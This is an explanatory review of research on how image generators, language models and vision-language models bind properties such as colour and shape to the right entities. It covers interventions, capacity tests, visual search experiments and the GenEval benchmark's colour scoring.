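FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1, accepts a reference image alongside the prompt, so an image edit can take a property from a picture instead of a word. For example, a user can supply a plain blue image and ask for a chair "in this color". Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, traced how the blue reaches the chair. They blocked either the text or the new image from attending to the reference. They also copied text vectors from one edit into another that had the same instruction but a different reference.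 They used a vision–language model to judge the results.

| Intervention | Colour | Style | A person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text can't attend to the reference: property lost | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| New image can't attend to the reference: property lost | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| All text vectors copied: property transferred | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Only padding vectors copied: property transferred | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
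| Only the instruction's own vectors copied: property transferred | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

Colour and style mostly travel through the text stream, even though the instruction never names them. They are stored on the padding tokens, with very little on words such as "chair". In a further test, Ge and colleagues let the text attend to the reference up to a certain block and then cut the reference off completely. The chair still took the reference's colour if the cut came after the tenth shared block. Style still carried over if the cut came after the eighth block with separate streams.

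Each colour edit involved one object and one colour, so the padding tokens didn't have to record which object the colour was for. A request to give a chair the colour of one reference and a lamp the colour of another would test whether they can.

Ge and colleagues say that a person's identity passes directly from the reference to the new image, not through the text. The copying results fit this, since text vectors almost never transferred an identity. But identity was also lost in 45.6% of edits when only the text was blocked, which is a high rate if the text carries no identity information. Some of those edits might have failed without any blocking, or the text may help select the right person in the reference without storing that person's appearance.

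## How language models track which property belongs to which entity

Language models face the same problem in text alone. Suppose the prompt is "The apple is red. The cup is blue. What colour is the cup?" The model has to retrieve "blue" rather than "red", although both colours appear in the prompt. General knowledge doesn't help, because cups can be any colour. The pairing has to be somewhere in the vectors that the model computes from this text.

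Like CLIP's text encoder, a language model works from left to right and computes a vector for each token. But it doesn't have to compress the text into a single vector, so the last token of the question can attend to "apple", "red", "cup" and "blue" separately.

### Identifiers shared by an entity and its property

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a matching label to each entity and its property. For the apple and the cup, the four vectors would be

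apple + e₁, red + a₁, cup + e₂, blue + a₂

Here e₁ and a₁ together form the identifier of the first pair, and they contain nothing about apples or redness. To answer the question, the model looks up the colour whose identifier matches the one on "cup".

This scheme only adds the labels, unlike the tensor product, so it works only because the words keep separate positions. If the model summed these four vectors, the superposition problem would return.

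Feng and Steinhardt tested it mainly on LLaMA 30B, an open model from 2023, with people and countries instead of objects and colours. The text placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question asked for the city where one of them lived. If the labels are simply added, then averaging over many texts and subtracting the vectors for first countries from those for second countries should cancel out the countries themselves and leave

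Δ = a₂ − a₁

They estimated Δ from 500 samples, added it to the vector for "France" and subtracted it from the vector for "Thailand". This swaps the identifiers but leaves both countries where they were. The model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often its answers still matched the original text.

| Identifiers swapped | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
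|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – | – |
| Countries | 0% | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| People | 0% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

The scoring compared only the two cities, so a model that had lost the pairing would have been right about half the time. An accuracy near zero means the model almost always ranked the other person's city higher, which is the text equivalent of an attribute swap. Swapping both sets of identifiers restored the right answers, because each person again matched the right country. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

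Position in the text can't explain this. In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people appeared to trade places, and the answers hardly changed.

The identifiers also work across topics. In a task with three people and three countries, removing the identifiers reduced accuracy to about 30%, close to the chance level of 33%. Adding identifiers from sentences about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for identifiers from the original task. The identifiers therefore contain little information about what they label, although one question-answering task in the paper involved a different mechanism.

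These results hint at a limit on how many entities a model can track. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the identifiers of two pairs close together, accuracy fell to about 50%. A text with more entities needs more identifiers that the model can tell apart.

### Looking up the answer

Matching identifiers must somehow turn into an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how this happens, mostly in Llama 3 70B. Their account uses labels for order, such as "first object" or "second colour". Applied to the apple and the cup, it would run as follows:

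1. The model labels "cup" as the second object and "blue" as the second colour.
2. It copies the label "second object" to the vector for "blue", where it serves as an address.
3. When "cup" appears in the question, another copy of "second object" moves to the last token and serves as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the label "second colour".
4. The model uses "second colour" as a new pointer, which brings back the word "blue".

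Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. In one story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned.

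Copying the last token's vector from the second story into the first after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it at layers between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the vector must have contained a reference to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the first story.

The experiment used 80 cases, each with only two characters, and the model had answered all of them correctly. The results therefore explain how binding succeeds but give little evidence about why it fails. They do show that a swap can happen if the pointer shifts from "second" to "first", because the model will then retrieve the other entity's property without having lost either property.

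Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied entities with several properties, using texts that gave each person a birthplace and a current home. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found one direction that encoded which person a city belonged to and another that encoded whether it was the birthplace or the home. The two directions form a grid with one cell for each person and relation. Moving a city's vector into another cell made the model treat that city as the answer for the new cell's person and relation.

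Properties can also change during a text, as when someone repaints the cup. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that pass on the updated binding, so that the model retrieves the new property when asked about it later.

### What changes with twenty entities

Order works well as an identifier for two or three entities. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested up to 20 and found that models also use other routes to the answer. They separated these with pairs of texts like the following:

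| Text | Pairs, in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | Tea |
| Second text | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | Pie |

They copied the last token's vector from the second text into the original, just before the layer that retrieves the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

- **Positional retrieval** looks for the second pair, because Ann was in the second pair, and gives "jam".
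- **Lexical retrieval** looks for the pair that contains "Ann" and gives "ale".
- **Reflexive retrieval** follows a pointer to the answer "pie" itself and gives "pie".

Models need the reflexive route when the answer appears in the text before the word that the question mentions. If the text is "The cup is blue" and the question is "What is blue?", the vector for "cup" can't contain anything about "blue" because "blue" comes later. Instead, the model copies a pointer to "cup" forward to "blue" and follows it back to "cup".

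With 20 groups of entities, positional retrieval determined nearly all the answers when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% when it pointed to a middle group. For middle groups, the model often chose a group near the right position instead, which suggests that the positional information was only approximate. Lexical and reflexive retrieval were more precise there.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula for the score of group i:

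Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex [i = l] + w_ref [i = r]

The three mechanisms point to groups p, l and r. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for middle positions. The weights set how much each mechanism contributes. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the model's probabilities, the formula scored about 0.95. Exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

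Because Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed the experiment to make the mechanisms disagree, the 20% figure isn't an accuracy score. The mechanisms agree in ordinary text, and when the researchers made two of them point to the same group, the model consistently chose that group.

Long texts weaken this backup, though. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted more filler between the groups, lexical retrieval lost influence. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had also nearly disappeared for the first half of the groups, except the first one. Repeated words should also make lexical retrieval less reliable. Every entity in these texts had a different name, but if a list contains a cup on the table and a cup on the shelf, the word "cup" doesn't identify a single group.

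Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many entity-task pairs it takes for recall to break down. They listed entities with a task for each, added random tokens, and asked for one entity's task. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which recall drops below the midpoint between the model's score on a single pair and chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test could register. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for models trained with newer ones.

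Larger models didn't always have a higher capacity. In the Pythia family, capacity stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. But in a finer test of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity rose roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling the size would multiply capacity by about 1.8. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so we can't infer from these results how many entities a current assistant can track.

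A model that fails to recall an entity's task may have lost the tasks altogether rather than misbound them. If it retains the list of tasks but not which entity each belongs to, guessing from the list would still be right 1/K of the time on average for K entities. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses this stricter baseline, which is 12.5% for its eight entities, compared with about 4% for guessing among all the tasks in the pool.

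Interference also affects much larger models. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters and found that retrieval accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interfering information, with no sign of levelling off.

### Two facts on one word

In most of these tests, each fact has its own words. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined what happens when two facts share a word, using sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model reads "food" only after both people and both verbs, so the vector for that word, or for the full stop after it, has to record both that Alice prepares food and that Bob consumes it.

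Many models answered "food" when asked what Bob prepares, although the sentence pairs food with Alice. Qwen3-32B performed barely above chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, regularly got the question wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey discarded answers that named neither object, so in every error they counted, the model had swapped "food" and "drinks".

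Most models scored almost perfectly when the same facts appeared in four separate sentences. The models also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has two people and one object but lets the model store each fact on a different name. A shared position is therefore the likely cause of the errors, although the original sentences are also unusual English that some models may have failed to parse.

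This may be partly because a model can store information that it cannot use for every purpose. Bogdan and Lindsey trained probes on Qwen3-32B to predict the traits of characters in a list. At the words describing one character, the probes could also predict the previous character's trait. The two traits occupied nearly separate directions, much like two object slots.

But the model used the second slot only for some purposes. If the text said that Alice was tall and then described Bob, changing the copy of Alice's information on Bob's words affected answers about who came after Alice. It had almost no effect on answers about whether anyone was tall or who the tall character was. For those questions, the model relied on the information on Alice's own words.

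In these tests, the models had to answer immediately. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model can avoid the problem if it reasons in writing first and rewrites the sentence as separate facts.

Training may determine whether a model learns to bind at all. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on sequences of two entities and their attributes, then swapped the identifiers, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done. The swap always produced the other entity's attribute when the training data was varied, but only 44% of the time when every word had a fixed role in training, and 23% of the time when there were only five words. This resembles the explanation that CLIP's weakness comes from what its training rewards.

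Li and Webb conclude that data matters more than architecture, because a network without attention also learned to use identifiers. But that network received each word in its own section of the input, so the result doesn't show that a system would bind equally well if it had to compress everything into one vector.

### Many instructions at once

A written specification can also require many things of one text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an influential test in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 specified words in a text (*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, 2025). The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of words and then declined more sharply.

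*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) used more varied instructions, including demands for a particular format and for named sources. The table shows the average share of instructions each model followed when asked for advice.

| Model | 1 instruction | 5 instructions | 16 instructions | 20 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
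| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

These rates are per instruction, so answers that followed all 20 must have been very rare. The three models were nearly equal at five instructions and far apart at 20, so a short test would have missed most of the difference. All three predate the leading models of December 2026, which may do better.

Some of the decline comes from conflicts between instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* tested 231 pairs of instructions on Sonnet and found that the main source of conflict was the requirement to use JSON, a structured data format. A model that fails to combine JSON with another instruction may still have kept track of both.

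Repeating one task over many items also causes errors. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found that every model it tested became less reliable as the number of items grew. With 1,000 or more items, no model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded more than 40% of the time.

### Dropped or misapplied

None of these scores measures how often a model applies an instruction to the wrong item. A model told to include the word "harbour" somewhere in a report can leave the word out, but it can't attach it to the wrong entity. If it is told to list the cup at £8 and the plate at £5, however, it can either omit a price or swap the two. A test that only counts correct prices would treat these errors alike.

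*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) gave seven models lists of rules for replacing words and measured misfires, or wrong replacements, separately from rules that the models failed to carry out. A misfire is not necessarily a swap between two rules. GPT-4o mini had the highest estimated capacity, reaching the 50% level for following rules at about 36 rules. Misfires became more common when the text called for more replacements, but they stayed so far from the 50% level in every model that the paper gives no capacity for them. Dropped rules seem to have been the bigger problem in this task.

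Agents, which act by calling software tools, can fail mainly by acting on the wrong item. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), no model chose the wrong tool, but models from every family sometimes used the right tool on the wrong target. For example, they emailed the wrong Alex, or rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. These cases resemble misbinding but may have other causes. Some tasks were ambiguous by design, such as a request to delete an old launch plan when there were several, and the mistake there was to act without asking.

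There is little evidence on true exchanges in summaries, tables or code. Researchers could test for them directly by asking a model for a table of ten products with different prices, colours and sizes, then comparing every value in the output with every product in the request, as Tian and colleagues do for generated people. This would distinguish exchanged values, which would match another product, from dropped values, which would match none.

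Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences are better evidence that misbinding also happens with text. The models that failed swapped properties between entities, and most models avoided this when each fact had its own words. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that the vectors for separate image patches keep far more of the pairings than a summary vector does. In both cases, misbinding is more likely when facts share a representation, but the success of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that training can overcome this.

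## Vision–language models on scenes with shared features

When a picture contains a green L and a red T, a vision–language model has to record which colour belongs to which letter and find the right letter when asked about it. Researchers have tested this with search tasks like Treisman and Gelade's.

### Search, counting and description in 2024

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on pictures with 4 to 50 distractors. Half of the pictures also contained a target, which was a green circle among red circles in the easy version and a green L among red Ls and green Ts in the hard version. There were 1,000 pictures of each kind, and the same number with rendered 3D objects.

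When the target had a unique colour, all four models were right every time, regardless of the number of distractors. When the target shared a feature with every distractor, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The unique-colour scenes contained just as many objects, so the number of objects alone can't explain the drop.

In a counting task with 1 to 20 objects, the models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3, had a similar limit when asked for a given number of animals or foods. Because identical objects have no colours to swap, the counting results concern telling objects apart rather than pairing colours with shapes.

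The third task was to list every object in a picture of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of misbinding by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. In {green X, green triangle, yellow triangle}, the first two objects are green and the last two are triangles. A model that paired the colors and shapes incorrectly might report a yellow X.

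Vision–language models made more errors describing pictures as the number of triplets rose, and so did image generators drawing similar scenes from prompts. Edit distance, the measure of error for descriptions, is the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. It counts a forgotten object as well as an invented yellow X, so the result shows that shared features make descriptions worse, but not how many errors were misbindings.

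In a final experiment, the models saw a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". Campbell and colleagues presented the three pairs either in one image or in three separate images. They also asked the models to name all the features.

| Model | All features, one image | All features, split | Analogy, one image | Analogy, split |
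|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 85% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 56% | 60% |

Splitting the image helped GPT-4v most, as we would expect if objects in the same image interfere with one another. But splitting may also have given the model a more detailed view of each object. Gemini named every feature correctly but did little better than chance on the analogies, so its errors there probably did not come from binding failures.

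### Newer models on similar searches

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, ran a similar search on newer models, with a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Every model was perfect when the target was the only red letter. These are the results for the hard version with 32 letters:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 90% |
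| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each figure comes from 50 pictures, so 98% means one mistake. Nearly all the errors were missed targets, so GPT-4o must have answered "no" to almost every picture. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, leading models in mid-2026, came close to solving this search.

Wick counted the tokens the models used for reasoning to see whether they checked letters one at a time. GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter when the target was present, and its token count rose and fell much as human search times do. But it used only about three more per letter when the target was absent, whereas people slow down more in that case. Opus 4.8 typically used about five tokens for a whole picture, far too few to list 32 letters, and was right just as often. Some models can therefore do this search without writing out their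 steps.

In another task, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 counted up to four Ts among Ls with 97% and 99% accuracy. The 2024 models started to fail at six objects, so this result doesn't show whether the newer models still have that limit. Opus 4.8 also had trouble with a search that involves no binding. When shown only vertical bars and asked whether any bar was tilted, it was right 51 times out of 100.

Smaller models still made many errors when the target was defined by a combination of colour and shape. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models from 2025 on the same displays of 4 to 256 objects. The models answered without reasoning. The target was a plain yellow square or, in 3D scenes, a yellow cube. The models' error rates were below 5% when the target had a unique colour, but reached 40% to 50% in large displays where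 the other objects were yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles.

### Finding an object by its position

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, examined how a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, keeps track of objects. They gave it a picture of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the last one. They found three stages:

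1. In layers 5 to 15, the model matches each phrase in the caption to an object in the picture and adds that object's position to the vectors for the phrase.
2. In layers 18 to 21, a group of attention heads uses those positions to work out where the undescribed object is.
3. In layers 21 to 27, another group of heads uses that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape from the image.

Position serves the same purpose here as the identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found in text. It links an object's colour to its shape because both are in the same place, although it contains no information about either. In Treisman's theory, location has a similar role in human vision.

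If this account is right, exchanging two objects' positions inside the model should exchange their colours in its answers. Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a grid and questions about the colour of a given shape. As Feng and Steinhardt had done with identifiers, they averaged over many examples, here to get the difference between the key vectors of image patches at two positions, A and B:

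D = E[x_B − x_A]

They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model made attribute swaps, giving the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions.

They then compared pictures whose objects shared features with pictures whose objects were more distinct. When objects shared features, the model represented positions more weakly and made more errors. To test whether the weak positions caused the errors, they replaced the model's vector at layer 18 with an average vector from pictures with more distinct objects, in which the missing object was in the same place.

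| Objects | More distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement closed about half of the gap, but it also gave the model the correct position of the missing object, which would probably help whatever the cause of the error. It would be useful to know whether the replacement helps as much with the 21% of errors on 16 more distinct objects. If it does, weak positions would not explain why shared features are harder.

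These errors also can't be illusory conjunctions in the strict sense. The nine objects with shared features covered every combination of three colours and three shapes, so any combination of those features that the model named was in the picture. The model must have named an object that the caption had already described. This is a failure to keep track of objects. It may have the same cause as joining a colour to the wrong shape, but it is a different mistake.

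Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the positions. One possibility is that the first stage is harder, because "red square" partly matches every red object and every square.

### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid misbinding by attending to objects one at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar method for models called pointing, in which the model writes down the coordinates of each object in turn.

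They first studied Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point to objects by writing their coordinates. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention moved to the corresponding object, most precisely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. This shows that the attention controls where the model points.

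Next, they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 pictures of 50 coloured letters. One learned to answer immediately whether a target, such as a blue H, was present. The other learned to go through the picture, writing each letter's coordinates, shape and colour until it found the target. The training pictures had at most one target. The test pictures had between 1 and 50 targets, all in combinations of colour and letter that had never been targets in training.

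Both versions were almost perfect with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate with more. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut that worked only with one. This isn't good evidence of misbinding, because when all 50 letters are blue Hs, there are no distractors to interfere.

The results for counting are similar. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, the pointing version could count 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. But no correct answer in training was above 10, so the direct version may simply have learned not to give higher numbers, whereas the pointing version could keep adding to its list.

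Haputhanthri and colleagues also found that the method worked best when the coordinates came immediately before each description, and less well when dots replaced the coordinates or the description came first. A list of objects helps less when the descriptions aren't tied to locations, which may explain why the 2024 models made so many errors in the search task even though Campbell and colleagues had told them to describe each shape before answering.

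The method requires training. Without it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted very poorly even when told to point. Haputhanthri and colleagues used computer-generated examples for each task, which they say is unlikely to be practical for a broad range of tasks.

### Do binding errors show that models have reusable parts?

Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors imply something good about the models, namely that they have compositional representations. In such a representation, one code for "red" serves for every red object, so whatever a model learns about red triangles can help it with red squares. Their argument is roughly as follows:

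1. Objects interfere with one another only if the model represents them using some of the same features.
2. If the model had a dedicated code for every combination, such as one for red squares and another for green circles, the objects wouldn't interfere.
3. The models make more errors when objects share features, so the objects do interfere.
4. The models must therefore represent objects using shared features.

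The second premise is true only if the dedicated codes are easy to tell apart. Suppose a model has one detector for green Ls and another for green Ts. A blurry green letter might activate both, so the model would make more errors when distractors resembled the target, even though it had no general code for "green". Dedicated detectors would be less likely to report a yellow X when shown a green X and a yellow triangle, since neither object is a yellow X. The kind of error is therefore better evidence of whether a model has general codes for features than the number of errors.

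In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) asked three open models to choose the colour of an object in a real photo. The options were the object's true colour, a colour that usually belonged to another object in the photo, and an unrelated colour. When the models were wrong, they chose the other object's colour 62% to 77% of the time, where 50% would indicate no preference. There were few errors, and the preference was statistically significant for only one model, LLaVA-NeXT. The preference largely disappeared under one wording of the prompt when a grey image replaced the photo. In a similar analysis of spatial questions, however, one model still preferred the nearly correct answer without seeing the photo, so language habits can produce the same pattern.

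The third premise depends on ruling out other reasons why shared features might lead to errors.

Low resolution could explain failures in Campbell and colleagues' letter task without any misbinding. The easy search required only colour, while the hard search also required telling an L from a T, so a model that saw colours well but letters poorly would pass the first and fail the second. Wick blurred the letters to check for this, and accuracy held up, but the test included only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which rarely failed anyway.

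Zhang and colleagues have a better control, because the models they tested also searched for a yellow square among yellow circles. The models were highly accurate on this search, so they could recognise the shape. They could also recognise the colour, and had trouble mainly when they needed both to find the target. But when the target differed from the other objects only in its plain surface, the models missed it about half the time in displays of 256 objects, so poor vision probably explains some of the errors in searches that involved texture.

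**Crowding.** Zhang and colleagues' easy and hard displays contained the same numbers of objects, so density alone can't explain the difference. Unlike people's errors, the models' errors also hardly depended on where the target was. A poor view can still make binding harder. When Huang and colleagues raised the camera in rendered scenes so that the objects overlapped less, the share of binding information beyond features in DINOv2 rose from 45% to 59%.

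In large displays, the models strongly favored one answer, either "present" or "absent". With yellow circles and blue squares, they missed at most 9% of targets but reported a target in more than half of the displays that had none. In the hardest 3D search, they favored "absent" and missed up to 79% of targets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on a default answer when a scene is too complex.

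That seems right for the 3D search, but I think the false reports are better evidence of misbinding. Zhang and colleagues' displays allow the same kind of comparison as Treisman and Schmidt's conjunction and feature displays. When the displays had only blue squares and blue circles, with no yellow, error rates stayed below 5% even for 256 objects. Models that guessed whenever a display was large should have made false reports there too. The models made false reports when yellow and square were both present but on different objects, as we would expect from a system that had lost the pairings of color and shape.

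One of Zhang and colleagues' results helps to show what kind of feature sharing matters. When they replaced some of the yellow circles and blue squares with blue circles, the search became easier for people, probably because they could ignore everything blue. It became harder for the models, although the new distractors shared no features with the target. If only similarity to the target mattered, the models should have improved too. The feature triplet explains this better. A yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form a triplet, which could lead a model to report a yellow square that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the result to the greater variety of distractors, which would also explain it.

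Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the codes are not entirely separate, so the codes could be partly shared and partly dedicated. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring how similar Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors were for single objects in 16 combinations of colour and letter. If the codes share features, the vector for a green T should be more similar to the vector for a green L than to the one for a red L, whereas dedicated codes should make it equally different from both. The measured pattern correlated at 0.93 with the prediction for shared features and at 0.63 with the prediction for dedicated codes.

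The two predictions overlap because each has every object most similar to itself, and this overlap raises the second figure. Suppose that shared features give a similarity of 1 for the same object, 0.5 for objects with one feature in common and 0 for the rest, while dedicated codes give 1 for the same object and 0 for all others. These two patterns correlate at 0.63, so a model with purely shared features would still correlate at 0.63 with the dedicated pattern. If a third of each object's code were specific to its combination, the correlations would be about 0.97 with the shared pattern and 0.80 with the dedicated one. The result therefore favours mostly shared features, although it can't rule out a small dedicated part.

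A representation can also be specific to combinations and still consist of reusable parts. Huang and colleagues found this in DINOv2's summary token. Their quadratic probe recovered 17.9 bits of binding information when it had separate weights for every object. It still recovered 15.5 bits when it had to use the same colour weights for all red objects and the same shape weights for all squares. Most of the binding information it recovered was therefore a product of a colour part and a shape part.

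Campbell and colleagues' conclusion is probably correct for the models in these experiments, but having reusable parts doesn't mean a model can combine them reliably. A model that wrongly reports a yellow X may well have general codes for "yellow" and "X" but has combined them incorrectly. Making few errors doesn't show that a model lacks shared features, either. GPT-5.5 made almost no errors in Wick's search, but it may have shared features and a better way of keeping each object's features together, rather than a dedicated code for every combination.

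### Whether fine-tuning has to reduce generalisation

Campbell and colleagues also predict that fine-tuning on pictures with many objects would reduce binding errors only by replacing the shared features with dedicated codes, which would make the model generalise less well to new combinations. They suggest processing objects one at a time, or using object slots, to avoid this problem.

In the pointing experiments, the direct version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was almost perfect on single targets whose combinations of colour and letter had never been targets in training. Dedicated codes should damage this kind of generalisation. The model did fail on larger numbers of targets and objects, which at first seems to support dedicated codes, but its difficulty was with the new number of targets.

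Chodavarapu tested a common form of fine-tuning that uses hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. NegCLIP's training used the same idea. Chodavarapu's training set had 1,996 multiple-choice questions about colours, positions, counts and parts. Chodavarapu trained each of the three models three times and tested them with a grey image to see how much they could answer from the text alone.

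The training barely changed scores on colour questions. LLaVA-1.5 went from 73.3% to 72.4%, and LLaVA-NeXT stayed at 79.0%. When tested without the image, both models scored slightly higher after training than before, which suggests that they had learned which colours were likely answers. The prediction is about what happens when fine-tuning fixes binding, so a method that leaves colour binding unchanged can't show what the models would lose if it were fixed.

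Spatial relations are a more useful test. Like colour binding, they require the model to give each object the right role, since "left of" and "right of" differ only in which object is on which side. The table shows accuracy before and after training. The last two rows come from CV-Bench, which uses other photos and differently written questions. For its spatial questions, Chodavarapu averaged over both orders of the two options, because some models chose the option in one position more often.

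| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chodavarapu's own test questions | 48.5% → 51.1% | 53.0% → 59.8% | 52.2% → 52.6% |
| Spatial relations, CV-Bench | 57.6% → 60.8% | 62.8% → 85.9% | 63.8% → 69.8% |
| Counting, CV-Bench | 53.3% → 48.2% | 63.1% → 64.2% | 61.5% → 59.0% |

LLaVA-NeXT's large gain on spatial relations partly carried over to other words. In another run, Chodavarapu trained it only on questions whose answer was left or right, so that "above" and "below" appeared only as wrong answers. Its accuracy on above-and-below questions in CV-Bench still rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning must trade generalisation for accuracy. However, the other two models gained much less, and LLaVA-NeXT gained only about three points on true-or-false questions,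 even when trained on spatial questions alone.

LLaVA-1.5 became worse at counting and more likely to answer that absent objects were present, but these declines don't look like a loss of reusable parts. On a test where half of the right answers were "yes", its share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%, which is a change in its tendency to agree.

An earlier version of the training did far more damage, cutting LLaVA-NeXT's counting accuracy from 63.1% to 12.6%. The drop was caused by an error in the training objective, which hardly measured the answers because about 97% of the positions it scored were image placeholders. It could easily have been mistaken for the predicted loss of generalisation.

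To test the prediction directly, researchers could train a model on scenes with many feature triplets, leave some combinations of colour and shape out of the training set, and then test the model on those combinations. If binding errors decreased for familiar combinations but not for new ones, and the vectors for objects that share a feature became less similar, Campbell and colleagues would be right about the trade-off. If errors decreased for both while the vectors stayed similar, the model would have learned to combine shared features more reliably.

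## GenEval and GenEval 2: from two coloured objects to ten requirements

The models in the last section answered questions with known answers. An image generator produces a new picture each time, so someone has to check whether it matches the request. People are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a judge model. The judge must match each colour to its object, and it can get this wrong just as the generator can.

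### How GenEval scores two colours

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote 553 short prompts for six tasks: one object, two objects, one coloured object, several copies of an object, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours. The two-colour task has 100 prompts, and the generator draws four images for each. For "a photo of a red apple and a blue cup", the scoring would run as follows:

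1. An object detector looks for an apple and a cup and outlines each one. If either is missing, the image fails.
2. The program crops the image to the cup and paints everything outside the cup's outline grey.
3. CLIP compares the result with "a photo of a red cup", "a photo of a blue cup" and so on for every candidate colour, and the best match becomes the cup's colour.
4. The program does the same for the apple.
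5. The image is correct only if both objects have the requested colour. There is no partial credit.

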